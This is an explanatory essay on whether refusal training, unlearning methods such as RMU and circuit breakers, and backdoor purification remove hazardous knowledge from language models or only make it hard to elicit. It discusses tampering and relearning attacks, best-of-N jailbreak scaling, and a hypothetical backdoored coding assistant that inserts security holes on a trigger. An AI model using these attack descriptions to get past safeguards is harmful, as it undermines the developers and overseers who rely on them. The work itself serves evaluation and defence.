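# Hard to Find or Absent: What Jailbreak Defenses, Unlearning and Backdoor Removal Do to Bad Behavior

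## Jailbreaks, unlearning and backdoors

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text, some of which contains dangerous information. Developers have several ways to keep a model from giving it out. Suppose one company trains a model on much of the public internet, including virology papers, while another removes those papers before training. Both companies then train their models to decline questions about how to make viruses spread more easily. When a user asks such a question, both chatbots reply, "I can't help with that." If the user gets past the refusal, the first model will give the answer, but the second will only guess because it wasn't trained on the papers.

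The dangerous answer is hard to find in the first model, but an attacker with enough attempts, computing power, data or skill can still get it. It is absent from the second model, which never learned it in training, so no prompt will bring it out. In practice, the more common case is a model that learned something dangerous and that somebody then tried to fix. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ask whether unlearning truly removes hazardous knowledge or merely "obfuscates" it. The same question applies to jailbreak defenses and backdoor removal.

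### Weights, activations and training

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. The model breaks the user's input, called the prompt, into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The intermediate results are called activations. Many papers call them representations because they carry information about the content of the text. Activations last only while the model is processing a text, so whatever it keeps from training must be stored in the weights.

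Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The loss is a number that is high when the model assigned a low probability to the token that actually came next, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower it (gradient descent). Łucki and colleagues point out that removing everything harmful from that much text beforehand is nearly impossible. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen by the developer, for instance to make the model polite, good at medicine, or unwilling to discuss weapons. It starts from the pretrained weights and often changes them only a little, which is one reason to doubt that fine-tuning deletes much.

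### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists role-play, social engineering, strings of gibberish and very long inputs among the types of jailbreak. The standard defense is refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on human judgments of which reply is safer. Some developers add adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that worked and train the model to refuse those too.

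Researchers score a defense by the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the bad behavior within a stated budget. This rate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a judgment about which replies are harmful. Another language model usually makes that judgment, and Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even a harmless one.

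Companies also use filters, which are separate programs that screen prompts or replies. A filter doesn't change the model's weights. It can make a behavior very hard to elicit for customers who must use the company's servers, but it has no effect on someone who runs a copy of the model without it.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that refusal training steers the model into a refusal but leaves the internal states that lead to a harmful answer available to anyone who gets past it. Their alternative, circuit breaking, targets those internal states, the model's activations. In the version they recommend, representation rerouting, the developer fine-tunes the model on a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones. On harmful texts, the loss is the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original model's, with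 negative values set to zero, so training turns the activations until they are at right angles to the original ones. On harmless texts, the loss is the distance between the new and original activations, which keeps them close together.

A model trained this way should break down partway into a harmful answer, whatever prompt led it there. The training is harder to apply to models that already refuse well, because when they refuse a harmful request, the activations that need to be rerouted never appear. Zou and colleagues get around this by deleting the requests from the training texts and keeping only the harmful answers. They describe the result as removing the model's *ability* to produce harmful outputs, which is a much stronger claim than that it refuses more reliably.

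### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge behind the reply. If it works, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge because the model no longer has it. Interest in unlearning grew in response to privacy law, where the problem was to delete one person's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives a strict definition. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining on everything except the unwanted data, so that an adversary cannot tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. The retrained model is called the oracle model, and ideally researchers would check every method that needs less compute against it.

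Researchers can sometimes compare an unlearned model with an oracle, a model never trained on the data to be forgotten. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, fine-tuned other models on questions and answers about them, and then tried to make those models forget some of the authors. Since no real text mentions these people, a model fine-tuned without the ones to be forgotten is a proper oracle. Dangerous biology is harder to separate out. The relevant facts are scattered across papers, textbooks and web pages and mixed with facts that doctors need, so there is no definite list of documents to delete.

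In practice, unlearning starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the data whose effect should go, and the retain set holds data on which the model should perform as well as before. Gradient difference, which Maini and colleagues credit to Liu and colleagues, is about the plainest method that uses both. It trains normally on the retain set and backwards on the forget set, where it adjusts the weights so that the loss rises. The quantity it minimizes is

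loss = −(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set)

The minus sign causes trouble because a loss can rise without limit. Nothing in that term stops training once the model is merely ignorant, and a model pushed too far no longer writes intelligible sentences. Researchers therefore multiply the retain term by a coefficient and tune it. The main results of *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), for instance, come from models that lost at most 5 percent of their original accuracy on the retain set.

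RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the model's predictions out of the loss altogether. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer and one random direction *u*, which stays fixed throughout training. Write *h* for the new model's activation at that layer and *h*₀ for the original model's. The two parts of the loss, averaged over tokens, are

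forget loss = ‖*h* − *c*·*u*‖²  and  retain loss = ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

where *c* is a constant that sets the size of the target. When a text turns to the unwanted topic, the layer comes to put out a large, meaningless signal that later layers have difficulty processing; on other texts it carries on as before. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and Li and colleagues themselves allow that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

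Representation rerouting is derived from RMU, but replaces the random target with a right angle to the original representation. It began as a jailbreak defense, but *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also tests it as an unlearning method, so the two fields overlap. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, sorts unlearning methods by their intended effect, and puts gradient difference under removal and RMU under suppression. The survey also discusses findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge may in effect suppress it.

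### The WMDP-Bio benchmark

Many studies of unlearning for safety use WMDP-Bio to measure dangerous knowledge. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 1,273 expert-written questions with four answer choices each, so blind guessing scores about 25 percent. Newer papers such as *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still evaluate unlearning methods on WMDP. Researchers usually report WMDP scores next to a test of general knowledge such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, because a method that damaged the whole model would also lower the WMDP score.

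It is a proxy because a public list of questions about building weapons would help people build them. Li and colleagues instead collected questions about precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous knowledge, had at least two experts from different organizations check each one, and removed any questions the experts flagged as sensitive. They reason that a model that scores low likely lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores high may still be harmless because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

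The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that never saw the material. For a model that did see it and then went through unlearning, the inference assumes the very thing one wants to find out. The scoring helps a little here. Researchers normally don't wait for a written reply; they compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D and take the highest, so a refusal in words does not by itself lower the score. But a model can score 25 percent because it holds no relevant knowledge, or because RMU has jammed the path from the knowledge to the answer. (A score far below 25 percent would actually be evidence of knowledge, since a model can hardly miss the right answer so consistently without some way of picking it out.)

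### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior that somebody plants in a model during training and later switches on with a particular input pattern, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code but insert a security hole whenever a certain odd phrase appears in the prompt. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that this can happen easily because developers gather training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where an attacker can leave doctored examples. With language models, both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data can contain such examples, though later training may overwrite what earlier training planted.

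Some backdoor defenses try to detect doctored examples or corrupted models. Purification, the defense most relevant here, changes a backdoored model so that the trigger no longer works, for instance by further training on data the defender trusts. This is harder for the defender than the other two problems, because someone purifying a model generally doesn't know the trigger and may not know what it sets off. Someone who unlearns virology, by comparison, knows what the model should forget and can test for it. If a purified model behaves well on every test, the backdoor may be gone, or the tests may have missed the trigger. The attacker knows the trigger, and can use it with a single prompt as long as the backdoor survives and the original trigger still works.

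### What the attacker can touch

How hard a behavior is to find depends on who is looking and what access they have. Che and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model's inputs from tampering with its activations or weights, which gives three levels of access.

| Attacker access | What the attacker can change | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The text that goes into the model | Any user of a chatbot |
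| Internal activations | The numbers that pass between layers while the model runs | Anyone who runs a copy of the model |
| Weights | The model itself, by fine-tuning it or deleting parts of it | Anyone with a copy; to a limited extent, customers of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service |

Attackers may get a model's weights through a leak or theft, but often the developer has published them for download. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models resist tampering, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, and fine-tuning methods that need little compute have made it easier to remove their safeguards. Testing these models with prompts alone misses tampering attacks, which matter most.

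Che and colleagues argue that tampering is also a useful test for closed models. There are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so searching through prompts can only establish a minimum for how badly a model can behave. They compare testing by tampering to the way engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load.

Access also affects what a successful attack proves. A latent-space attack changes the activations but not the weights, so any knowledge it brings out should already have been in the weights. However, an attack optimized for a single multiple-choice question might make a model choose the right letter without knowing the answer, so Che and colleagues require one attack to work across all the questions. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it can teach the model new information. If an unlearned model can answer virology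 questions after a relearning attack, which is further training meant to restore the knowledge, it may have recovered what it once knew or learned it afresh from the new data. Łucki and colleagues therefore fine-tune mainly on very small data sets or on texts with little or no bearing on the questions. If a model can answer virology questions again after training on Wikipedia articles about unrelated subjects, the knowledge was still in its weights, because those articles could not have taught it virology.

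## What "hard to find" and "absent" mean

One can put a price on a behavior that is hard to find. For a given model, write

C(*b*, *a*, *q*) = the cost of the cheapest attack that uses access *a* and obtains behavior *b* at quality *q* or better

This is the elicitation cost, C. Attempts and compute are easy to price in money, but skill isn't, so any single figure for C is rough. More access never raises C, because someone who holds the weights can still type a prompt. A higher standard of quality either raises C or leaves it unchanged.

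Quality is easy to overlook. A judge that counts every reply other than a refusal as a success, a practice Rando and colleagues criticize, in effect measures how hard it is to get a reply of very low quality *q*. Ten prompts might be enough to get a vague paragraph about growing viruses. A protocol that would work in a laboratory could take thousands of prompts, or be impossible to get because the model never learned it.

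### Paying once or paying every time

Some attacks are expensive to find but almost free to repeat, while others take the same effort for every answer. If finding an attack costs *F* and each use costs *v*, then *n* answers cost *F* + *n*·*v*. Suppose one attack costs $5,000 to find and a cent to use, while another costs nothing to find but takes about $20 of retries per answer. The second is far cheaper for a single answer, but the first is cheaper after about 250 answers. A thousand answers cost about $5,010 with the first attack and $20,000 with the second.

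The person who spends *F* need not be the one who benefits, because once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can use it without having to search. The developer of a closed model can patch the jailbreak and force attackers to search again, and Rando and colleagues observe that developers often do. Developers can't do this for a model whose weights are published. One person can fine-tune away the model's safeguards and upload the result, and then anyone can elicit the behavior by downloading the modified model.

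C is a minimum over all attacks, including those that nobody has thought of. Finding an attack therefore gives a defender an upper bound on C, but a failed search shows only that the methods tried didn't work. The attacker and defender may also start with different knowledge, such as whether they know a backdoor's trigger. It makes sense to count this knowledge as part of the access *a*, because otherwise the same behavior in the same model would have two values of C.

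### No input produces the behavior

The most natural definition of absence is that no input makes the model produce the behavior. Taken literally, no language model meets it. The last layer puts out a vector *b*, each token *i* in the vocabulary has a vector *h*ᵢ of its own, and a function called the softmax turns the match between them into probabilities:

p(*i* | *b*) = exp(*b*·*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*b*·*h*ⱼ)

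An exponential is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every text has some chance of following every prompt. This holds for the oracle model too. If a dangerous recipe runs to 300 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one in 100,000, the recipe appears once in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ attempts. It is possible in the mathematical sense and in no other. (Chatbot software often discards the least likely tokens, which does set some probabilities to zero, but anyone running the model can switch that off.)

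One might repair the definition by having the model always pick its most likely token. Each prompt then leads to exactly one text, so a positive probability no longer guarantees that some prompt produces the recipe. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) comes close to restoring that guarantee. It proves that the stack of layers in a GPT-style model is surjective for almost every setting of its weights, meaning that every possible output of the stack comes from some input.

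The proof relies on a common design in which each block of the network computes *x* + *f*(LN(*x*)), where LN, layer normalization, rescales its input to a standard size. Because *f* only receives inputs of that size, its output is bounded, while *x* can be any size. To reach a target *y*, one needs an *x* equal to *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)), and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, implies that one exists. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result by getting GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a *New York Times* article published in 2025, years after the model was trained.

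The inputs in this theorem are arbitrary vectors fed directly into the network. A prompt can supply only the vectors that correspond to tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not carry over directly to prompts. A proof that an input exists also doesn't give an attacker a way to find it. Finding the input for the newspaper sentence requires already having the sentence. Still, if behavior that a model never learned counts as present because some unknown vector would produce it, the definition can't distinguish the model that was trained on the virology papers from the one that wasn't.

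### The weights carry no information

A second approach examines what training left in a model's weights and ignores its outputs. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, which is 1948. In an imagined second world, the WHO was founded in 1949 and every text gives that year. Suppose someone trains a model in each world and applies the same unlearning method to both. If the method really removes the fact, the two sets of weights should differ only by random variation in training, and nobody could tell from them which world a model came from.

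In symbols, let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method fully removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); *Y*) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. An ordinary model that knows the date supplies nearly the whole bit. At zero, even an attacker with unlimited computing power does no better than a coin toss.

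This condition catches a mistake that an accuracy test would miss. Suppose a developer trains the model to avoid the right year. It now answers "1949", and its score on the question drops to zero. But in the other world the same method would have produced a model that answers "1948", so anyone who knows the method can work out the truth by reversing the answer. Privacy researchers call this the Streisand effect. As *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) explains, an unlearned model that behaves too differently from a retrained one can give away what it was supposed to forget.

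The condition is also very strict, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. If a model stored the date in a code that would take a thousand years to break, the mutual information would still be one bit. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removal, and that making information hard enough to reach might be enough. They prefer the stricter target because developers often overestimate how hard their models are to jailbreak.

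Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, bring computing effort back into the definition with an idea from cryptography. An adversary receives either an unlearned model or a "mirror" model retrained without the forget set, and must tell which one it has. The adversary also has the original model, the data and both algorithms. In one version of the test it sees the weights, and in the other it can only query the model. Unlearning succeeds if no adversary with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing. They tried four published methods on small image classifiers, and all four failed.

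For safety, however, this is the wrong requirement. RMU scrambles a model's activations when a text is about virology, whereas a model that had never read about virology would make an ordinary, uninformed guess. An adversary could immediately tell the two models apart and still not know whether RMU had removed the knowledge of virology.

Two limits of Deeb and Roger's condition matter more in practice. As they say, it applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It also needs a question with a definite answer, so it doesn't cover an ability such as writing computer viruses, which is not a random variable with two values.

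### Why nobody can read absence off the weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an inspector cannot even tell from the finished weights whether the developer used a given document in training. Training proceeds in small batches, and each update to the weights depends on an average over the batch. A different batch can have almost exactly the same average. So a developer who has kept a log of the training can find every batch that contains the unwanted document and substitute one that doesn't contain it but would have moved the weights in the same way. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The altered log is a plausible record of training the same model without the document.

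They compare it to a castle built from Lego bricks lent by many friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder paints it to look exactly like another friend's and pretends never to have used it, instead of taking the castle apart.

Many researchers had defined an unlearned model as one whose weights could have come from training without the unwanted data. If forging is possible, the original model already meets this definition, and the developer doesn't need to do anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a developer can credibly claim only to have run a particular algorithm under outside scrutiny.

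The argument is a serious problem for someone who has a legal right to have their data deleted. It matters less when the concern is dangerous knowledge, because an unaltered model will still answer virology questions regardless of what its log records. The argument also doesn't apply to Deeb and Roger's condition, which compares what a method does across two possible worlds rather than assessing a single set of weights. For the same reason, no one can check that condition by inspecting a single model.

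### No easier to teach than an oracle

The remaining definition is comparative. Give the cleaned model and the oracle model the same lessons in the unwanted subject, and see how much training each needs to reach the same score:

R = training the cleaned model needs / training the oracle model needs

If R is close to 1, the cleaned model has no head start and the behavior is absent. If R is far below 1, something was left. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar measure, the Anamnesis Index, on which values near 1 indicate effective unlearning and values well below 1 mean that information remains.

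Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so it is unclear whether a model that recovers its knowledge in 200 steps has done so quickly or slowly. The oracle supplies that baseline. They also object that some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning, so a model can do well on the test with its knowledge intact. Testers can address this by trying several training recipes and counting only the one that needs the least training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) does this with learning rates, which set the size of each update, and judges a model by the rate that restores the most knowledge. An invented example shows why trying several recipes matters. The entries are the training steps needed to reach 60 percent on a virology test.

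| Model | Low learning rate | High learning rate | Cheapest | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Model A | 50 | 80 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 4,000 | 60 | 60 | 0.06 |
| Model C | 980 | 1,250 | 980 | 0.98 |

Model A clearly still has its virology knowledge. Model B looks four times as safe as the oracle when tested only at the low rate, but its protection fails in 60 steps at the high rate. The knowledge is absent only from Model C. A value such as 0.5 would be harder to classify, which suggests that absence may come in degrees.

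A behavior is absent if C is no lower for the cleaned model than for the oracle, with the same access and the same quality. R is this comparison for attackers who hold the weights, and the developer of a closed chatbot can make the same comparison for prompts. Comparing the two models' replies to ordinary prompts would be simpler but could miss a difference between them, because Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to copy an oracle's outputs almost perfectly still relearned much faster than the oracle.

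### Four hard cases

An unlearned fact may follow from facts the model is permitted to keep. Suppose a model has unlearned the WHO's founding year but retains the facts that the United Nations dates from 1945 and that the WHO came three years later. Anyone who asks in the right way can get the answer. The weights still carry information about the date, and so would the weights of a model retrained without any text that states it.

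*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates removal, which takes particular items out of the training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely, and argues that neither can substitute for the other. Suppression may leave the information in the model, and removal doesn't guarantee that the output goes away. If a company retrains its model without one patient's records, a user who types in the patient's address and age might still get a good guess at their illness, because the model learned from the records of similar people. The paper also cites CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because he appears in personal photographs in its training data.

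Judged by comparison with an oracle, the patient's illness is absent from the retrained model, because the retrained model *is* the oracle. I think this is the right verdict even though the user got an answer, because the deleted records no longer contribute anything, and any remaining danger comes from data that the company chose to keep.

**Dangerous skills can be built from harmless ones.** A model may be able to work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry and a general ability to plan. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the open problems of controlling what models can do, and Rando and colleagues note that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions. Deeb and Roger's condition doesn't apply here, because there is no single answer for the model to be ignorant of. The comparison with an oracle still works, because one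 can teach a model the skill and measure how long it takes to learn. Lee and colleagues did this with arithmetic, treating multiplication and division as the unwanted skills and addition and subtraction as the permitted ones. But an oracle that can assemble the skill from permitted parts will do so with little training, and the skill's absence then offers little protection.

**The attacker may supply the answer.** Any competent model will repeat a dangerous text if the user pastes it in and asks for a copy. Rando and colleagues call such attacks trivial because they reveal no meaningful vulnerability. Under the literal definition, they prove that the behavior is present in every such model. Under the other two definitions they don't, because the information was in the prompt and not in the weights, and because the oracle is just as likely to repeat the text.

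In a harder case, the user pastes in a virology paper and asks for help understanding it. An oracle with good general reasoning may help a great deal, so again the harm can be real even if the behavior is absent. With robots, even repeating what the user supplies is dangerous. Jiang and Haghtalab give the example of a drone. An attacker may already know what path would make it hit something at speed, and only needs the drone to fly it.

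**Some attackers can retrain the model to do anything.** Rando and colleagues point out that no model with public weights is strictly "unfinetunable", because whoever has the weights can always edit them. Given enough data and compute, an attacker can teach virology to a model that has never seen any. If "absent" meant that no attacker could ever produce the behavior, no behavior would ever count as absent from such a model. R assumes the attacker has this power and tests whether the cleaned model saves them any work.

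The comparison with an oracle handles these cases best because it never holds a cleaned model to a stricter standard than a model that didn't learn the material. It also covers skills, and researchers can estimate it by experiment. Its drawback is that the result depends on the choice of oracle.

### Which oracle, and which lessons

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, show that "unlearning" is used for two goals, each with a different oracle, or target model. Let *D* be the training data, *S* the forget set, and *S*_full all examples of the unwanted behavior in *D*. The oracle for what they call untraining is a model trained on *D* without *S*, while the oracle for unlearning proper is a model trained on *D* without *S*_full.

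The two oracles can differ greatly. If 10,000 documents teach a dangerous technique and the forget set holds 100 of them, a model retrained without those 100 will learn the technique about as well from the other 9,900. The original model therefore matches the first oracle without any changes. This may be acceptable for privacy, because the person who asked for deletion cares about their own records, but only the second oracle makes sense for safety.

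Nobody can list *S*_full for a model trained on much of the web. The forget sets that researchers use for language models may not even have been in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude very general abilities from their definition. The ability to detect edges in images, for instance, may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to remove.

Bogen and colleagues describe the same trouble with Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything to do with comics, spiders and the colors red and blue would wreck the model. Researchers have to judge where to stop, and their choice can decide the result. Suppose a cleaned model needs 400 steps to learn a dangerous piece of virology. An oracle trained on everything except the most dangerous papers might need 200, so R would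 be 2. An oracle trained without any biology might need 20,000, and R would fall to 0.02. Researchers who report success against an oracle should therefore state exactly what they filtered out of its training data, since a narrow filter makes the test easier to pass.

The teaching method is just as open to choice. R can change with the learning rate, the teaching material, the target score and whether one counts steps, examples or dollars. Trying more methods helps, but a more efficient one may always turn up. Hardly anyone can afford to train an oracle for the largest models. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that comparisons with a retrained model are generally not auditable, and proposes a test of statistical independence instead.

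### Refusal is a habit

Refusal training gives a model a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way, without removing any facts. If a model knows virology and learns to refuse questions about it, its weights still contain as much information about the answers as before. Such a model is also much easier to teach than an oracle, because training only has to break the habit of refusing. The answers are therefore hard to find, and refusal increases the effort needed to elicit them. Siddiqui and colleagues also class refusal training as suppression, and Bogen and colleagues say that most so-called unlearning of generative models is more like refusal training than forgetting.

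Sometimes the unwanted behavior is a disposition. For example, a polite model already has the knowledge it needs to insult the user. An oracle trained on text without insults would still have the vocabulary, and might pick up the habit from a few dozen examples. If a model trained not to insult people needs the same few dozen, R is 1 and the behavior counts as absent, even though anyone with the weights can restore it within minutes. For behaviors like this, the elicitation cost itself is the useful measure, and comparing it with the oracle's adds little.

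Backdoors combine the two. Most coding models could write insecure code anyway, but the link between that behavior and one particular phrase is information, and Deeb and Roger's condition fits it well. Let *Y* be the phrase that the attacker chose. After a perfect purification, the weights would be the same whichever phrase that was. The oracle is the same model trained without the doctored examples, and the attacker would need as much effort to get the backdoor behavior from it as to plant the backdoor from scratch.

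## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who can only send prompts can still send many of them. Chatbots normally choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a chatbot may refuse a request nine times and then answer it. Small changes to the wording add more variation. The number of attempts is therefore a natural measure of how hard it is to elicit bad behavior with a jailbreak. A success rate measured on single attempts can make this look much harder than it is.

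Let *p* be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. *N* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (*p*), the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent after 100 attempts and more than 99 percent after 500. Each further attempt multiplies the chance that all of them fail by 0.99, so that chance decays exponentially.

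The formula holds only if the attempts differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that they initially made the mistake of sending one fixed prompt 100 times to a model that always chose its most likely token, which in effect repeated a single attempt. Every reply looked normal on inspection. They now recommend counting the distinct replies.

### From one request to many

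The attack success rate (ASR) covers many requests at once. The first power law for jailbreaks came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and made random changes to the characters until the model complied or they had tried 10,000 times. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, they broke 41 percent of the requests within 100 attempts and 78 percent within 10,000. Across many models the ASR roughly followed

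−log(ASR) = *a*·*N*^(−*b*)

When most requests have been broken, the left side of the equation is almost equal to the share still unbroken, so that share falls roughly as a power of *N*. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at the full budget of 7,200 or 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

A power law falls much more slowly than exponential decay. If failures fall as *N*^(−0.4), making ten times as many attempts always leaves 40 percent of the failures. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how failures could follow a power law when failures on any single request have to decay exponentially. They confirmed from the data that single requests do follow exponential decay. The power law appears only in the average, because *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds,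 differs greatly between requests. In this invented example, *p* is 10 percent for a third of the requests, 1 percent for another third and 0.1 percent for the rest. The entries are the shares of requests still unbroken.

| Attempts | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
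| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Each group's figure drops quickly once it starts to drop, but the average declines slowly as long as a harder group remains. In the last row no harder group remains, so the average drops quickly too.

When difficulty varies continuously, the requests still unbroken after *N* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*N*. So if the share of requests with *p* below *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, the share still unbroken is roughly proportional to *N*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse: a power law with exponent *b* can arise only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b*−1). This also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was an exception in the earlier data. Hughes and colleagues had broken it on every request within their budget, and its success rate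 rose faster than any power law because it had no tail of very hard requests.

### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that *p* varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to *p*^(α−1)·(1 − *p*)^(β−1). Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution gives

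failures(*N*) = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+*N*) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+*N*)] ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·*N*^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small α puts many requests close to zero and makes failures fall slowly. (A remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) The constant in front drops out if one has already measured the failures at a smaller budget *n*:

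failures(*N*) ≈ failures(*n*)·(*n*/*N*)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this version on all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 points. The baseline, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true *p*, had a mean error of 12.04 points.

The baseline does badly because it assigns a *p* of zero to any request with no success in the first 100 attempts, which treats the request as unbreakable. A request broken even once in 100 attempts gets an estimated *p* of at least 1 percent, and at that rate it is practically certain to break within 1,000. Nearly all the requests that the baseline expects to remain unbroken at 1,000 attempts are therefore those with no success in the first 100. In one test against GPT-4.1-mini, the baseline predicted 77 percent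 success at 1,000 attempts and the Beta model predicted 89 percent, while the true figure was 93 percent. Most of the requests that had looked unbreakable at 100 attempts had therefore been broken by 1,000.

The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. For random character changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast for 95 percent success was 466 attempts, and the true number was 484.

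Since α depends on the attack as well as the model, the attack that works better with few attempts may work worse with many. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that uses a second language model to refine its prompts had a success rate of 60.5 percent after 5 calls, compared with 43.5 percent for random character changes. After 100 calls, the rates were 91.5 percent and 96.0 percent. They counted calls to the attacker's own model separately, because some attacks make few calls to the target but many to the attacker's model. One attempt can therefore take more model calls in one attack than in another, and success rates can't be used to rank two attacks or two defenses unless their budgets are also reported.

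### What a floor would look like

The Beta model can't represent absent behavior because it gives every request a *p* above zero, so failures fall toward zero as the number of attempts grows. If a share of the requests had a *p* of exactly zero, failures would level off at that share.

If a model has 50 percent failures at 100 attempts, an α of 0.4 and no floor, its failures at *N* attempts are 50·(100/*N*)^0.4 percent. With a floor of 30 points, only the other 20 points can shrink, so failures are 30 + 20·(100/*N*)^0.4 percent. The last column adds a model with no floor but a smaller α.

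| Attempts | No floor, α = 0.4 | 30-point floor, α = 0.4 | No floor, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 38% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 33% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 31% | 13% |

At 200 attempts, the two curves with the same α are seven points apart. A test on 100 requests has a sampling error of about five points, so it would barely distinguish them. A floor is even harder to distinguish from a slower power law. The last two columns agree at 200 attempts and differ by only three points at 1,000, although one model stays safe on 30 percent of requests however many attempts are made, while the other eventually fails on all of them.

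The slope is more informative than the level. On a log-log plot, a pure power law is a straight line, while a floor makes the line flatten. In the example with a floor, the local exponent is 0.16 at 100 attempts and 0.04 at 10,000. Detecting this flattening takes many attempts per request, many requests and a judge that makes few mistakes. Hughes and colleagues saw a plateau for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 that turned out to be an artifact. Their program stopped attacking a request once the automatic judge reported a success. Human graders later rejected some of those successes, so the requests counted as failures even though the program had stopped attacking them early.

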